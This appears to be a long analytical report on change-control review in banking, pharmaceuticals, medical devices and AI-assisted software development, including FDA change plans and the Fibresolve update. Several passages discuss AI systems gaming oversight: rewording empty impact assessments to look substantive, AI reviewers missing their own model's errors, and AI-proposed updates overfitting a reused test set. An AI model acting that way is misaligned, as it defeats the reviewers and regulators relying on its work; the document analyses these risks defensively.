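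Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work*, draw a similar distinction. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as meetings, forms and audits. The safety of work is how well the organisation protects people from harm. Safety work also reassures managers, satisfies regulators and shows customers that the company cares, so a company may have reasons to keep a form that protects nobody.

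Power, and Rae and Provan, offer explanations for why checks decay but don't measure how often it happens. The FCA's figures, however, show why a conscientious reviewer might gradually stop reading. Someone who reviews ten changes a week, of which 1.6 per cent fail, will see a failure about every six weeks. If reading the file carefully would catch one in ten of those faults, it would prevent roughly one incident every 14 months. A reviewer who skims saves time every day and may never learn which incident careful reading would have prevented.

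A reviewer who rejects a change also faces an immediate argument with a colleague who wants it, while approving a bad change may cause trouble only months later, after several people have signed. At JPMorgan, the traders wanted a lower VaR that week, whereas any harm from the unautomated spreadsheet would come later.

### The case that the procedure prevents harm

Defenders of change control can point out that prevented failures don't appear in any dataset. When a production manager reads the impact assessment and drops a plan to run a dryer hotter, there is no incident and often no record. A count of failures among released changes therefore omits the procedure's successes and always makes the procedure look worse than it is.

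The FCA found fewer failures at firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year. This gives some support to the idea that people get better at a procedure with practice. But firms may also keep their arrangements because they have had few failures, and rewrite them after a bad year.

A randomised trial of drug factories with and without change control seems unlikely, so the closest experiments come from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. After its introduction, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. When Ontario required its hospitals to report whether they used such checklists, nearly all said they did. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found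 no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals.

Neither study had a randomised comparison group, and the hospitals differed in many ways. Still, the contrast fits Rae and Provan's distinction. In the first study, teams had help introducing the checklist and changing how they worked. In Ontario, the government could see only that hospitals reported using it. A required form may do little to prevent harm unless people use it to think, rather than just fill it in.

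The records are useful even when they don't prevent a loss. JPMorgan's reviewers had listed the model's faults, so investigators could show what the bank knew in January and that nobody had acted on it. A bank that knows what went wrong can correct it, which may prevent another loss.

This evidence supports keeping the parts of the procedure that produce information, such as tests, comparisons and conditions with deadlines. The evidence for adding another signature is much weaker.

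### Why American regulators loosened the bank guidance

The agencies that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 had a related complaint, that banks were spending effort on models that hardly mattered. The old definition of a model was broad enough to cover many simple tools. The new, narrower definition seems meant to reduce the number of systems that need full model risk management and to clarify which ones do, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Banks can then concentrate their reviewers on the models that most influence their business.

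This is a reasonable answer to the decay that Power described. A validator who has to review 200 models every year, most of them trivial, will learn to do it quickly. If the bank drops 150 of them from review, the validator has four times as long for each of the rest. But the bank could instead dismiss three-quarters of its validators, and the guidance gives supervisors little basis to object.

The agencies removed many specific duties along with the yearly review. SR 11-7 suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their work, and called for a bank's board or its delegates to approve the policies on models each year. The new guidance includes neither provision. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance also drops the term "model owner". It now has a general remark about clear roles and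 accountability instead, so each bank decides whether to name one person to answer for each model.

Even firms that advise banks have reservations about the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the agencies no longer explicitly expect a contingency plan in case a model's supplier fails, and advises banks that depend heavily on suppliers to think carefully before dropping theirs. Patomak, a consultancy, suggests that banks may want to keep yearly reviews for their most important models, especially those with market assumptions that can go out of date. The agencies issued the guidance without first asking for public comment, as they had also done in 2011, although the Federal Reserve invited feedback afterwards.

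The new definition of a model excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it rested on statistical theory, but the error was in a subtraction and a division inside a spreadsheet. A bank that lists its spreadsheets separately from the models they feed could now leave that calculation out of its model reviews. The bank can avoid this by treating everything between the raw data and the reported number as part of the model.

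The JPMorgan case can support either side of the argument about enforcement. The bank approved its model while the stricter guidance was in force, so detailed expectations didn't prevent the failure. But the pressure to approve came from inside the bank, and a reviewer who wanted to resist could at least say that supervisors would object. That warning is weaker under SR 26-2, because supervisors no longer criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance.

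The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks manage models, including generative and agentic AI. The answers would be more useful if banks reported how many faults their reviewers found, how many of those they corrected before release and how many others appeared afterward.

### Warning signs an auditor can measure

The system that stores a company's change records already holds most of the evidence an auditor needs to tell whether the company's reviews have become a formality.

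The rejection rate is the easiest place for an auditor to start, as long as it includes changes that reviewers sent back or authors withdrew. Comparing reviewers is more informative than the company's average. If colleagues with similar work reject 6 per cent of changes, the chance that an equally strict reviewer would approve 60 in a row is 0.94⁶⁰, or about 2 per cent. A run like that is a reason to read some of the 60 files, though the reviewer may simply work with careful engineers.

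Copied text is another sign. A program can compare each impact assessment with earlier ones and report how many sentences are the same. Some repetition is harmless because every form has standard wording, but it is a concern when the answers stay the same although the change is different, or when a file about one product contains the name of another. An AI system can reword the same empty answer every time, so for its records the auditor should check whether the assessment lists the parts that this change affects and reaches a conclusion that would be wrong for the previous change.

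The audit trail usually shows when a reviewer opened a file and when they signed it. A file with 40 pages of 400 words each takes over an hour to read at 250 words a minute. A signature after 50 seconds means the reviewer read the file somewhere else or didn't read it. A long interval is weaker evidence, since people leave files open over lunch. The auditor can also look for clusters of approvals, such as 30 in the last ten minutes before a release.

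Dates can show that staff wrote the justification after the decision. The auditor compares the server's time stamps with the sequence the procedure requires, and counts impact assessments finished after release, limits set after the test and training completed after the new instructions took effect. Emergency changes need a separate count because some of their documents are due later. They made up between 3 and 5 per cent of changes in the FCA's review, but nearly 20 per cent at some firms. A share that high may mean that a firm has old systems that often break, or that its staff have learned that emergency changes get approved faster.

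Failures among approved changes are the most direct evidence. If changes classed as minor fail as often as major ones, the company's triage isn't separating them by risk. An auditor can also take the files of ten changes that failed and ten that didn't, remove anything written after release, and ask an experienced reviewer from another department to pick out the failures. If the reviewer does no better than chance, the files don't contain the information that approvers need.

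It is also worth recording whether each error in a bank's models made the risk look too low or too high. If the errors were accidental and reviewers caught both kinds equally well, about half of those found later should have made the risk look too low. The chance of nine or more out of ten doing so would be about 1 per cent. Such an imbalance may arise because, as Kwak suspected, people look harder for errors when they dislike the answer.

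JPMorgan's case suggests also counting approvals whose conditions are overdue. In each of these, a reviewer found that the change needed repairs, but it may still be in use without them.

Managers can improve most of these figures without improving the reviews. A board that knows an auditor counts rejections can turn down a few harmless proposals each quarter, and reviewers can leave files open for an hour before signing. Results are harder to fake when the auditor plants a fault. With a senior manager's permission, the auditor submits a realistic proposal with a known error, such as a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average, and blocks its release whatever the reviewers decide. If the reviewers approve eight out of ten such proposals, the company can estimate that its reviews catch about one in five errors of that kind.

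## When changes arrive faster than people can review them

Even if a company's reviewers catch most planted faults, they can review only as many changes as they have time for. AI systems can write changes much faster than a company can hire people to review them.

### How many changes there are

The financial firms in the FCA's review each made roughly 3,000 changes a month on average in 2019, counting every routine update to their computer systems. Changes to medicines and bank models take longer, partly because of the 30-day and two-month notice periods and, for drugs, effectiveness checks that often last three months.

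Software firms that use AI heavily work at a different pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. The company's developers produced 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 7,000 a month. By April 2026, output per engineer had nearly doubled, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

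AI's share of new code has risen quickly elsewhere. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that the share at Google rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent a year later and 75 per cent in 2026, and that human developers review the code. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which covers more than 500 companies that use DX's measurement software, puts the average share at 24 per cent in late 2025 and 52 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

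A higher share doesn't have to mean more changes, because AI may only be writing what people would have written anyway. Volume has grown less evenly than the share. Among teams that use CircleCI, a service for testing and releasing software, average activity rose 59 per cent in a year, but most of the increase came from the top 5 per cent of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* reports an eightfold increase in output per engineer at Anthropic by May 2026. If an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' work, eight times as much work of the same kind would take 32 hours to review.

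Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. About 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But an engineer who tells an AI agent what to build and corrects it along the way is closer to an author than a reviewer, so someone else still has to check the result.

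### What 10,000 changes a month would take

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every change would take about 3,300 hours a month, or 21 people working 160 hours each. Few people can read code closely all day, so if each person reviewed for four hours a day, the company would need 42 reviewers.

If a company makes 10,000 changes a month but has only enough staff to review 9,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 every month, without limit. After a year, 12,000 changes are waiting, and a new one waits 40 days for review. The program changes in the meantime, so some of the tests run on the waiting changes are out of date.

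Delays become serious well before reviewers run out of time, because changes arrive irregularly and some take much longer to review than others. For one reviewer, a standard formula gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

T = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of changes the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The formula assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes on average can handle three an hour, so the results are:

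| Share of reviewer's time in use | Changes arriving per hour | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 96% | 2.88 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 2.97 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

Waits would be shorter if a team shared one queue, but they would still rise steeply as the team approached capacity. A manager who wants quick reviews therefore has to leave reviewers some spare time, which can look like waste.

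The company could instead clear the queue by spending less time on each change. If the volume doubles to 20,000 and the staff stay the same, each change gets 10 minutes. Suppose 2 per cent of changes are faulty, and reviewers catch half the faults in 20 minutes but only 30 per cent in 10. At the old volume, 100 of the 200 faulty changes got through. At the new volume, 280 of 400 do, nearly three times as many.

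If each of the 10,000 monthly changes stays open for three months, as many drug changes do, the company has 30,000 open at once. PIC/S expects companies to manage the collective effect of open changes, and 30,000 changes form about 450 million pairs to check for interactions. A program can rule out most pairs because the changes touch unrelated parts, but too many would remain for a committee to discuss.

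### What has happened to reviews and failures

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers reviewed more pull requests than people did, and people more often approved changes without commenting. But the share of merged changes that developers had to undo or repair did not rise.

That result is encouraging, but it has several possible explanations. The AI tools may have written better code, the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people missed, or human review may never have caught many faults. Developers also undo a change only if they notice a fault in it. The company had unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains in output as an upper bound for the industry.

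Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports much worse results. Faros, whose software tracks engineering work, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the quarters of highest use, pull requests were 51 per cent larger, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31 per cent more pull requests merged without any review. Incidents per pull request more than tripled.

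The last figure is hard to take literally. Faros also reports that monthly incidents rose by 58 per cent. If incidents per pull request rose by 243 per cent in the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16 per cent more. The figures probably come from different groups of teams, or a few teams with extreme results pulled up the average. Faros also left out any measure that had no statistically significant correlation with AI use, so its list is skewed towards measures that changed.

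Faros infers from the longer reviews that AI-written code often arrives in poor condition. That may be right, but a queue could cause the same delay. In the table above, when arrivals rise by 20 per cent, from 80 to 96 per cent of the reviewer's capacity, each review takes five times as long to finish, although the reviewer still spends 20 minutes on it. The two causes need different remedies, so a company should record the minutes a reviewer spends on a change separately from the days the change waits.

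*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests opened by AI agents consistently merged faster than people's, with a negligible difference in lines changed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster in every month it covered. In a typical project, the share of agents' pull requests that merged with no visible review fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the 14 per cent for people's.

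These findings are compatible with Faros's. In its data, agents opened fewer than 1 per cent of pull requests, and people opened the rest, often with AI-written code in them. A large increase in changes could also slow every review while agents' changes still merged faster than people's, perhaps because agents get simpler tasks. A visible review may also consist of only a single click to approve.

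Google Cloud's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the report on its DORA survey, reported that greater use of AI was associated with less stable software, and that teams with strong automated testing and fast feedback cope better with more changes. Faros disputes the second point because well-run teams in its data deteriorated as much as others. In the DORA survey, 95 per cent of respondents relied on AI, but 30 per cent had little or no trust in the code it wrote. AI tools have improved a great deal since DORA ran the survey in mid-2025.

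The evidence is fairly strong that AI increases the load on reviewers, but mixed on whether it makes software fail more often. A company would need to measure its own failure rate to know whether AI has raised it.

### Five ways to reduce the load

These are the main options for the company with 10,000 changes a month, which would otherwise need 3,300 hours of reviewing:

| Response | Human reviewing time per month | Works best for | Main weakness |
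|---|---|---|---|
| Review in batches of ten | 1,000 hours, at an hour per batch | Nearly identical changes | One fault holds up nine good changes |
| Review a random sample of 300 | 100 hours | Faults that occur often | Misses rare, severe faults |
| Rely on automated tests | Only for changes that fail | Exact requirements | Misses anything nobody specified |
| Let AI reviewers select changes for people | 380 hours, under the assumptions below | Careless slips | May share the author's mistakes |
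| Limit the number of changes | As many hours as the company has | Changes that need full review | Useful changes wait |

Batching makes sense when an AI system replaces the same outdated command in 400 places, because a reviewer who understands one replacement can check the others quickly. It works badly for unrelated changes. If each change has a 1.6 per cent chance of causing an incident, the average in the FCA's review, a batch of ten has a 15 per cent chance of causing at least one. When the batch fails, someone has to find out which change is responsible. The FCA also found that firms that made smaller releases had better results.

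A team at Bloomberg, the financial data company, chose small changes instead. *Pomona* (2026) describes the team's AI tool, which finds and repairs weaknesses in code. The team accepted 32 of the tool's first 39 pull requests. It then limited pull requests to 100 lines, and a program now rejects anything longer. Line count is only a rough guide to review effort, since a one-line change to a dose calculation can take longer to check than 90 lines of renamed files.

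Sampling saves the most time but gives weaker assurance than people tend to expect. Suppose reviewers find no faults in 300 changes picked at random. If a share p of all changes were faulty, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the company can't rule out 100 faulty changes among its 10,000. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty changes they read, the company can't rule out 200.

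Sampling is less likely to catch rare faults. If five of the 10,000 changes could each kill a patient, a sample of 300 has an 86 per cent chance of containing none of them. The company would have to review about 4,500 changes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

An AI system's changes also vary much more than tablets from a validated process, so finding 300 good ones is weak evidence that an unusual one is good. The company can do better by combining sampling with triage. If 500 of the changes touch sensitive components, people could review all of those and a random 300 of the rest in about 270 hours.

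Automated tests can check every change, so people need to look only at the failures. For a precise requirement, such as an alarm within 10 seconds, a good test is more reliable than a tired reviewer. But a company that runs thousands of tests also gets false failures. If each of 2,000 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, 86 per cent of harmless changes will fail at least one. Engineers will get used to rerunning tests until they pass, and a change with a real fault that appears only occasionally may pass on the second attempt.

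*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that the odds of merging were about half as high for AI-written security changes that included test code as for those that didn't. Reviewers may have found the tests unconvincing, as the study suggests, or agents may have added tests mostly to more difficult changes. Changes that went through longer automated checks were slightly more likely to be merged.

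### What AI reviewers can and can't add

Of the five responses, only AI reviewers can read every change for meaning at any volume. In Faros' data, AI agents went from reviewing no pull requests to reviewing a quarter of them. According to DX, Dropbox, the file storage company, has agents rate the risk of each change, and the developer and the human reviewer then decide what to do.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good changes. With 200 faulty changes among the 10,000, it flags 160 of those and 980 good ones. People then have 1,140 changes to read, which takes 380 hours. If they recognise every real fault, 40 faulty changes still get through.

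This assumes that the AI reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the author's. Suppose instead that 60 of the 200 faults come from misreading a requirement, and that the reviewer, built on the same model, misreads it the same way. It catches 80 per cent of the other 140 faults but none of these 60, so 88 get through. A second AI reviewer of the same kind would at best reduce the other 28 to about six, and the 60 misreadings would remain however many copies the company added. A person, a different model or a test based on the original requirement is more likely to find them.

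Companies have little direct evidence on how large this effect is in practice, because many studies of AI reviewers measure comments and merges instead of faults. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined GitHub's Copilot reviewer. At any given time, bot-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were 21.5 per cent less likely to merge than pull requests it had not reviewed, while human-written ones it had reviewed were about 4 per cent more likely to merge. Copilot may have exposed weak bot-written changes, or the projects may have been more reluctant to accept them.

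AI reviewers don't necessarily save time either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but added comments and didn't make reviews faster. It also cites a study of more than 22,000 AI-written comments, which found that developers were much more likely to act on those that proposed specific code. Automated and human reviewers both missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful.

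A company can test whether its AI reviewer favours code written by the same model. The company plants the same faults in code written by people, by that model and by a different model, removes any sign of who wrote it, and compares the share of faults the reviewer catches in each group. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faults in people's code but only 50 per cent in its own model's, the company should use the 50 per cent figure when it decides how many changes people must read.

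### Limiting changes to what people can review

The company can also stop the AI system from opening more changes than people can review. The Bloomberg team did this by having a team member start the tool manually each time they wanted another pull request.

For larger numbers of changes, a limit on how many can wait for review works better than a monthly quota. If reviewers finish 500 changes a day and the system may have no more than 500 waiting, a change waits about a day on average. When several reviewers are ill, the queue moves more slowly and the system opens fewer changes, without anyone adjusting a target.

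Waiting for human review delays useful changes. If the AI system could write 20,000 of them in a month and people can review only 10,000, half have to wait. The company can reduce the loss by putting the most valuable changes first, but some of the delayed ones may be repairs that would protect patients, so it should reserve some reviewing time for urgent fixes.

The limit can also fail. If managers measure review capacity by the number of approvals, reviewers can increase it by reading less carefully. If the limit covers only the number of changes, the AI system may make each change larger, so the company also needs to limit their size. Managers should raise the limit only if reviewers still catch as many of the faults planted to test them as before.

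### Too few hours or too little understanding

All these calculations assume that a reviewer with enough time can judge the change, which may not be true. Suppose a pump maker hires 21 good programmers to clear its queue. They can spot a misspelled variable on the first day, but they don't know why an engineer who left in 2019 made the pump wait before restarting after a blockage. If an AI system removes the wait because it looks unnecessary, another hour with the code may not help them work out whether it was.

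Engineers traditionally gained this knowledge by writing the program, repairing it and reviewing each other's work. When AI writes most of the code, they do less writing and repairing, and a reviewer who approves changes without comment learns little. According to research he and his colleagues cite, AI-written code weakens developers' understanding of their own programs, long reliance on AI can erode their skills, and maintenance is falling to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. The code at the company they studied also grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million in roughly two years, which left engineers with more to understand.

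According to Faros, AI-written code often has sensible names and follows the style of the surrounding program, so reviewers have to work out what problem it was meant to solve before they can find a fault in its logic, and this work falls mainly on senior engineers. With high AI use, the number of different pull requests each developer dealt with in a day also rose by 67 per cent, which leaves less time to think about each one.

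A company can run a small experiment to find out whether its reviewers lack time or understanding. It plants faults in a set of changes, then gives half the reviewers 20 minutes per change and the other half 40. If the reviewers with 40 minutes find many more faults, time is the problem, and more staff or fewer changes will help. If both groups miss the same faults, the reviewers don't understand the program well enough. The company can then repeat the experiment with people who helped build the program. If they find the faults in 20 minutes, the company still has the missing knowledge, and these people can teach it to others before they leave.

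If they don't find them either, adding reviewers won't solve the problem. The company can have engineers write some of the important changes themselves, and ask reviewers to predict what a change will do before they see the test results. Both leave less time for clearing the queue. Until somebody can explain how a sensitive component works and why, the company should keep AI-made changes out of it.

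## Approving a class of changes in advance

Drug and device regulators can approve a class of changes in advance when the changes come too often to judge one by one. The company and the regulator agree once on limits and tests, and later changes that stay within the limits and pass the tests go ahead with little or no further review. Drug makers had this option first, and the FDA now offers it for medical AI, which developers may want to retrain every few months.

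### Design spaces and change protocols for medicines

A drug maker's design space is the approved region within which a move from one group of settings to another doesn't count as a change. The limits for one setting can depend on another. Suppose the tablet maker's tests show that granules reach the right moisture after 80 to 100 minutes at 50 °C, or after 62 to 78 minutes at 60 °C. A move from 90 minutes at 50 °C to 70 minutes at 60 °C then stays inside the design space. Drying for 90 minutes at 60 °C falls outside it, even though 90 minutes is acceptable at 50 °C and 60 °C is acceptable for a shorter time.

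Q10, the guideline on quality systems, still expects the company to evaluate a move inside the design space internally.

A design space covers settings, but a company may also want to replace the dryer or open a second factory. For planned changes like these, ICH Q12, adopted in 2019, offers the post-approval change management protocol. The company first sends the regulator a protocol that describes the change, its risks, the studies it will run and the results it will accept. Once the regulator has approved the protocol, the company runs the studies. If the results meet the criteria, it usually reports the change through a less demanding filing than it would otherwise need, such as a 30-day notice instead of a prior-approval supplement. If they don't, the company has to follow the ordinary rules.

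### What an FDA plan contains

In December 2022 Congress wrote predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) into the law on medical devices. The FDA authorises such a plan together with a device, and the maker can then make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a reissue of a text from December 2024. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker must follow its authorised plan, and departing from it generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded in law.

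A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- Data. The maker explains how it will collect new cases, establish the correct answer for each and keep the test cases away from developers. Test cases should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data.
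- Retraining. The maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new cases. It also explains how it will limit overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training cases that don't hold for other patients.
- Evaluation. The maker sets the measures, statistical tests and pass limits, and compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one.
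- Updates. The maker describes how it will install the new version, inform users and monitor performance. The FDA also asks whether it has a plan for restoring the previous version.

The third part is the impact assessment. For each change, the maker compares a device with only that change to the unmodified device, and discusses the benefits and risks, including bias. It also describes how the changes would affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The maker writes the assessment before building any of the new versions, so much of it is a forecast.

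The plan doesn't replace the company's own change control. The maker still has to document each change and its analysis under its quality system.

### What a plan cannot cover

By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes on either side of the line:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
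| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Two more smartphones with cameras that meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more of them, and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

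In the last example, the maker trains a model on the same images to find collapsed lungs, and the new model is as accurate at this as the existing model is at finding misplaced tubes. The maker still needs a new application because the FDA never reviewed that use or the tests for it.

A maker also has to test the change by the method in its plan. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to test it against a different standard for correct answers from the one in the plan. The maker therefore needs a new application.

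The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for these changes. In practice, makers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI.

If a change misses its criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as damaged scans sent by a hospital. But a maker that wants to release an update has a reason to find such a cause, so someone outside the development team should decide whether to allow the second test, and the file should contain both results.

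### The Fibresolve update

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors must distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when scans are inconclusive they may need to remove a piece of lung. Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of the disease. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change plan.

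Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom are affiliated with Imvaria, describe an update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The first version used only the scan. The second version adds another type of neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). The second version combines the two networks' results. If any of the extra information is missing, the system uses the first version.

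Imvaria had specified this change in advance, along with the tests. Like the original, the new version had to detect more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80 per cent of those without it (specificity). The company also had to show, allowing for chance, that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data.

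The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% (34 patients) | 44.6% (37 patients) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without it | 86.6% (188 patients) | 88.0% (191 patients) |
| Correct answers in all | 222 | 228 |

Allowing for chance, the change in sensitivity was between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 9.1 points, and the change in specificity was between a loss of 0.5 points and a gain of 3.7 points. Both ranges exclude a 10-point loss, so the update passed.

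These results don't establish that the new version is better. The two versions differed on only 10 patients, and the new one was correct for 8 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also call the improvement modest and not statistically significant. The new version had no breathing measurement for 29 patients and used the old version instead, so the two could not differ for those patients.

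Both versions detected just 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, the group that was hardest to diagnose. The plan allowed an update with no improvement in this group because it required only that the new version not be much worse than the old one.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They also checked whether each plan's public documents reported four elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the documents for 72 per cent of the plans reported all four. The FDA may have seen the missing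 elements in the full applications, but hospitals and patients can't check them.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a much higher share, 16.7 per cent (28 of 168 devices from 2024). The period could explain part of the difference, since Dabek and colleagues included 2023, when the FDA authorised the first of the plans they found.

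The difference in period probably can't explain the whole gap. If both counts are right and cover the same kinds of device, only 15 plans remain for the other 626 devices from 2023 and 2025. That would mean makers used plans far less in 2025, just after the FDA finalised its guidance. The studies therefore probably counted differently. Almarie and colleagues searched the FDA's public summaries by hand and may have included plans that Dabek and colleagues did not. Their list of devices may also have been shorter, because 794 devices in three years is an average of 265 a year.

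Either way, most devices have no plan. One reason may be that a plan is worth the work only for a maker that expects frequent updates. Almarie and colleagues found that a 510(k) for an AI device took a median of 151 days. That wait is too long for a maker that wants to retrain every three months, but manageable for one that updates every three years. Other makers may not know yet which changes they will want. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a "missed opportunity" and say the barriers to wider use remain unidentified.

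The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device manufacturers, also objects on legal grounds, calling the FDA's guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for these plans, according to BioWorld. The law isn't limited to AI, and the FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on plans for medical devices in general, according to HLC's *AI as health care*.

### The European Union's AI Act

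The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. Its rules for high-risk systems, which will cover many medical devices, require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

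Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, consider it unsettled how detailed such a description must be. If "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" were enough, the exemption would cover almost any change. The FDA asks for much more detail, including the data, the tests and the thresholds for passing them.

Khan and Saeed also raise a problem that a plan can't easily solve. Many medical systems run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may retrain the model without anyone at the hospital doing anything. The device maker can't describe in advance a change that its supplier will choose, but it can pay the supplier to keep one version available and treat any move to another version as a new change.

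### When the measure misses the harm

A plan protects patients only if its tests measure what could hurt them. Suppose the maker of the patient monitor retrains its model, and false alarms fall by a fifth while the monitor still detects the same share of unstable patients. If each alarm now comes four minutes later, some patients may die, but the update would still pass unless the plan also set a limit on delay.

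Someone reviewing a single change might notice the delay in the results. Under a plan, people have to think of it before the first update, and anything they miss affects every later update. The FDA asks makers how they will ensure that improving one measure doesn't worsen another too much, and which high-risk groups of patients they will examine separately. These are good questions, but answering them well depends on knowing what can go wrong.

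Monitoring after release may not reveal the problem either. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

### When changes start to fit the test

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested the new version of Fibresolve on the same 300 patients as the original, and acknowledge that this was not a new, independent validation. They also say this kind of comparison is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7 per cent of these patients, so collecting another 300 like them would be slow and expensive.

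Using the patients a second time probably did little damage, but using them twenty times could make the results meaningless, even if no developer ever saw a patient's diagnosis.

Suppose an AI system proposes 20 useless updates to a model that gets 222 of the 300 patients right, as the first Fibresolve did. Each update changes the answer for 10 patients, and each new answer has an even chance of being right. The company keeps an update only if the total number of correct answers rises, which requires at least 6 of the 10 new answers to be right. The chance of that is about 38 per cent, and an update that succeeds adds 3.3 correct answers on average. The expected gain after 20 proposals is:

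20 × 0.377 × 3.26 ≈ 25 correct answers

The score rises from 222 to about 247, or from 74 to 82 per cent, but the model is no better for new patients than it was at the start, because the company has selected the updates that happened to suit these 300 people.

A second set of 300 patients would probably expose the problem. The score on it would be close to 74 per cent, and chance alone usually moves a score from 300 patients by only 2 or 3 points. The company could keep such a set in reserve and use it once a year. It could also limit the number of attempts and tell the AI system only whether an update passed. Those restrictions would slow the process but not stop it, because the company would still keep every update that passes.

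The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it, but its guidance doesn't limit how many times the data can be used. A company should set a limit in its plan.

### When permitted steps add up

A device can also get slightly worse with every update. Suppose a new version of Fibresolve had to be no more than 10 points worse than the previous version. With about the same margin of error as in the real study, a version that lost 3 points of sensitivity would pass. After four such updates, sensitivity would have fallen from 41 to 29 per cent, even though every update had passed.

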